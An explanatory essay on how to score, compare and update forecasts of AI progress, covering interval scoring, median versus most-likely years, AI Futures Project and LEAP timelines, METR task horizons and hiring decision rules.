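Suppose two forecasters had given 80 per cent intervals for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, one of 20 to 40 per cent and the other of 10 to 70. By Todd's account, the result was 53 per cent. The narrow interval has a width of 20 and misses by 13, so it scores 20 + 10 × 13, or 150. The wide one contains the result, so it scores its width, 60. An interval of 0 to 100 always scores 100, which is worse than the 60 for the interval of 10 to 70. A point projection of 30 per cent, treated as an interval with no width, scores 230.

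The formula rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Raising the upper end of an 80 per cent interval by one point adds one point for width, but removes ten points of penalty if the outcome lies above it. This improves the expected score only while the chance of such an outcome is more than one in ten. The same applies to the lower end, so forecasters get the best expected score by leaving a 10 per cent chance on each side.

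A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the LiveCodeBench Pro result as 33 per cent, and by that figure the narrow interval wins by 20 to 60. The people scoring a forecast need to agree in advance on who will measure the outcome and how.

The choice of unit also affects the score. The five-year task-horizon interval is 1.5 million hours wide, which would outweigh every other forecast in an average. Measured in doublings, it is 11.7 wide, against 2.3 for the one-year interval. Scoring in doublings makes more sense for a quantity that grows exponentially, but forecasters should know the unit before they answer, because it changes which errors are penalized most.

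### Forecasts of when

A milestone forecast gives the chance that AI will have reached a defined threshold by each of several dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029, 9 per cent in 2030 and 8 per cent in 2031. The remaining 44 per cent covers later years and the chance that it never happens. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster gives an 85 per cent chance that the milestone won't arrive then. The median falls in 2031, when the running total passes 50 per cent.

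Journalists confused these two dates when they reported on AI Futures Project's forecasts. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticises The Guardian, The Independent and others for comparing its old most likely year with its new model's prediction. That comparison exaggerates the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. The new model also produced a third kind of date, calculated by setting every input to its median. This date can differ considerably from the median of all the model's simulated dates.

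A forecaster's median can also move away from the scenario's date during the writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started. That median was 2027, and it had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

An answer of "never" causes a different problem, because it cannot be averaged with a year. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked LEAP's panellists two questions in its survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they would, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

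Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance of AGI by a given date. An 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent around 2057, although the Institute's heading gives 2050 without the condition. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two sets of answers. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also used two steps. The median expert first gave a 62 per cent chance of a major AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050, then estimated when it would come.

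### Why the dates differ

The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. The last medians it published in text, not just in charts, are from April 2026, and in August it said they had moved slightly earlier. The group uses "TED-AI", or top-expert-dominating AI, to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The TED-AI dates here are the group's January medians minus the shift of about a year and a half that it reported.

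| Milestone | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | About mid-2029 |
| TED-AI | Lifland | About mid-2033 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP superforecasters | 2028 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP experts | 2030 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP public | 2037 |
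| AGI, if before 2100 | LEAP superforecasters | 2047 |
| AGI, if before 2100 | LEAP experts | 2050 |

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. The same panel of experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and AGI to arrive twenty years later. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and convince most of the panel that it qualifies. TED-AI must be more skilled, but it could exist inside a company long before customers could buy it at that price.

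The forecasts are also based on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. LEAP's panellists had to account for anything that might delay AGI. A planner who uses the AI Futures Project's dates therefore has to allow separately for regulation.

These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. Both groups use METR's task horizon, so their forecasts can be compared under the same definition. At the start of LEAP's survey, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half, so reaching eight hours required 2.4 more doublings. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5, which puts eight hours in early 2027. LEAP's experts forecast 2030, so they evidently expected slower progress in addition to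 setting a higher bar for AGI.

People can still disagree about what a short definition requires. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier in April, partly because he cut the task horizon he thought it would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus' definition of AGI as too strict because it includes robotics and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

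In August the AI Futures Project tried to avoid the problem of choosing a task horizon by adding two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. The simple version of the second method subtracts 1, since a speed-up of 1 is no help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date for an automated coder is May 2028.

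The forecast date depends heavily on the value used for today's speed-up. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from it delays the date to about spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest much higher values, but Infobae reports that METR considered the company's informal staff polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

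All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because they share a model of how fast AI capabilities grow. The group also concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased when choosing the inputs. Its third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. He cut its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and its nearly 90 per cent chance by 2035 to 80 per cent.

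### Updating on named signs

A forecaster can also keep the forecast short and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose the department head starts with a one-hour horizon and thinks that doubling times of 89 and 207 days are equally likely. The horizon after a year would be 17 hours at the fast rate and 3.4 hours at the slow rate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came a year after the model with a one-hour horizon, was just under 12 hours. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, that result is 4.6 times as likely under the fast rate, and the department head should raise the probability of the fast rate from 50 to 82 per cent. Without METR's public tasks, the estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes, and the same calculation lowers the probability from 50 to 45 per cent.

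Updating forecasts more often doesn't always help. After three months, the two rates give horizons that differ by a factor of only 1.5, less than the usual error in measuring one model's horizon. After a year they differ by a factor of 5, and after two years by about 25. A quarterly review of this measure alone would mostly reflect noise, though several new models or other kinds of evidence could make it more useful.

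No study seems to have measured how often people should update AI forecasts. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions made frequent, small revisions. This doesn't prove that revising made them accurate, because better forecasters may be more willing to revise. For AI, the closest evidence is AI Digest's survey, where people who answered the FrontierMath question after OpenAI announced o3 forecast the result more accurately than those who answered before. The two groups were different people, but the announcement was clearly relevant to the question.

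A series of revisions can also reveal a forecaster's habits. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already account for it. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He may have met a run of surprising evidence, or he may have moved too little each time. His median then went back to 2035 before moving earlier again, so a hiring plan tied to it would have needed repeated rewriting.

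Forecasters who choose in advance which signs to watch, and write down what they expect to see, will find it harder to explain away a surprise. METR's report on Anthropic surprised some forecasters, and the blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to shorten their timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the AI Futures Project relies on, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi changed his own view little because he had already expected something similar.

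Deciding which measure of progress to watch is the hard part. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Naam would rather watch AI's performance inside companies, but that can mislead too. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give agents as the agents improved, so a completion rate could stay flat while the work got harder.

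The department head could track how well AI does the department's own work. If AI completes four out of five week-long projects at two reviews in a row, the department stops replacing programmers who leave. If the success rate hasn't changed for a year, it resumes normal hiring. Keeping the same set of test projects avoids OpenAI's problem, though running them takes someone's time. The rule works only for decisions the department can reverse, which excludes ordering a production line.

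New evidence doesn't always narrow the range. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its uncertainty should usually fall after another year of data, but could rise if progress was slow, because the possible dates would then span more years. The project's forecasters share evidence, but a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI were no closer than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.
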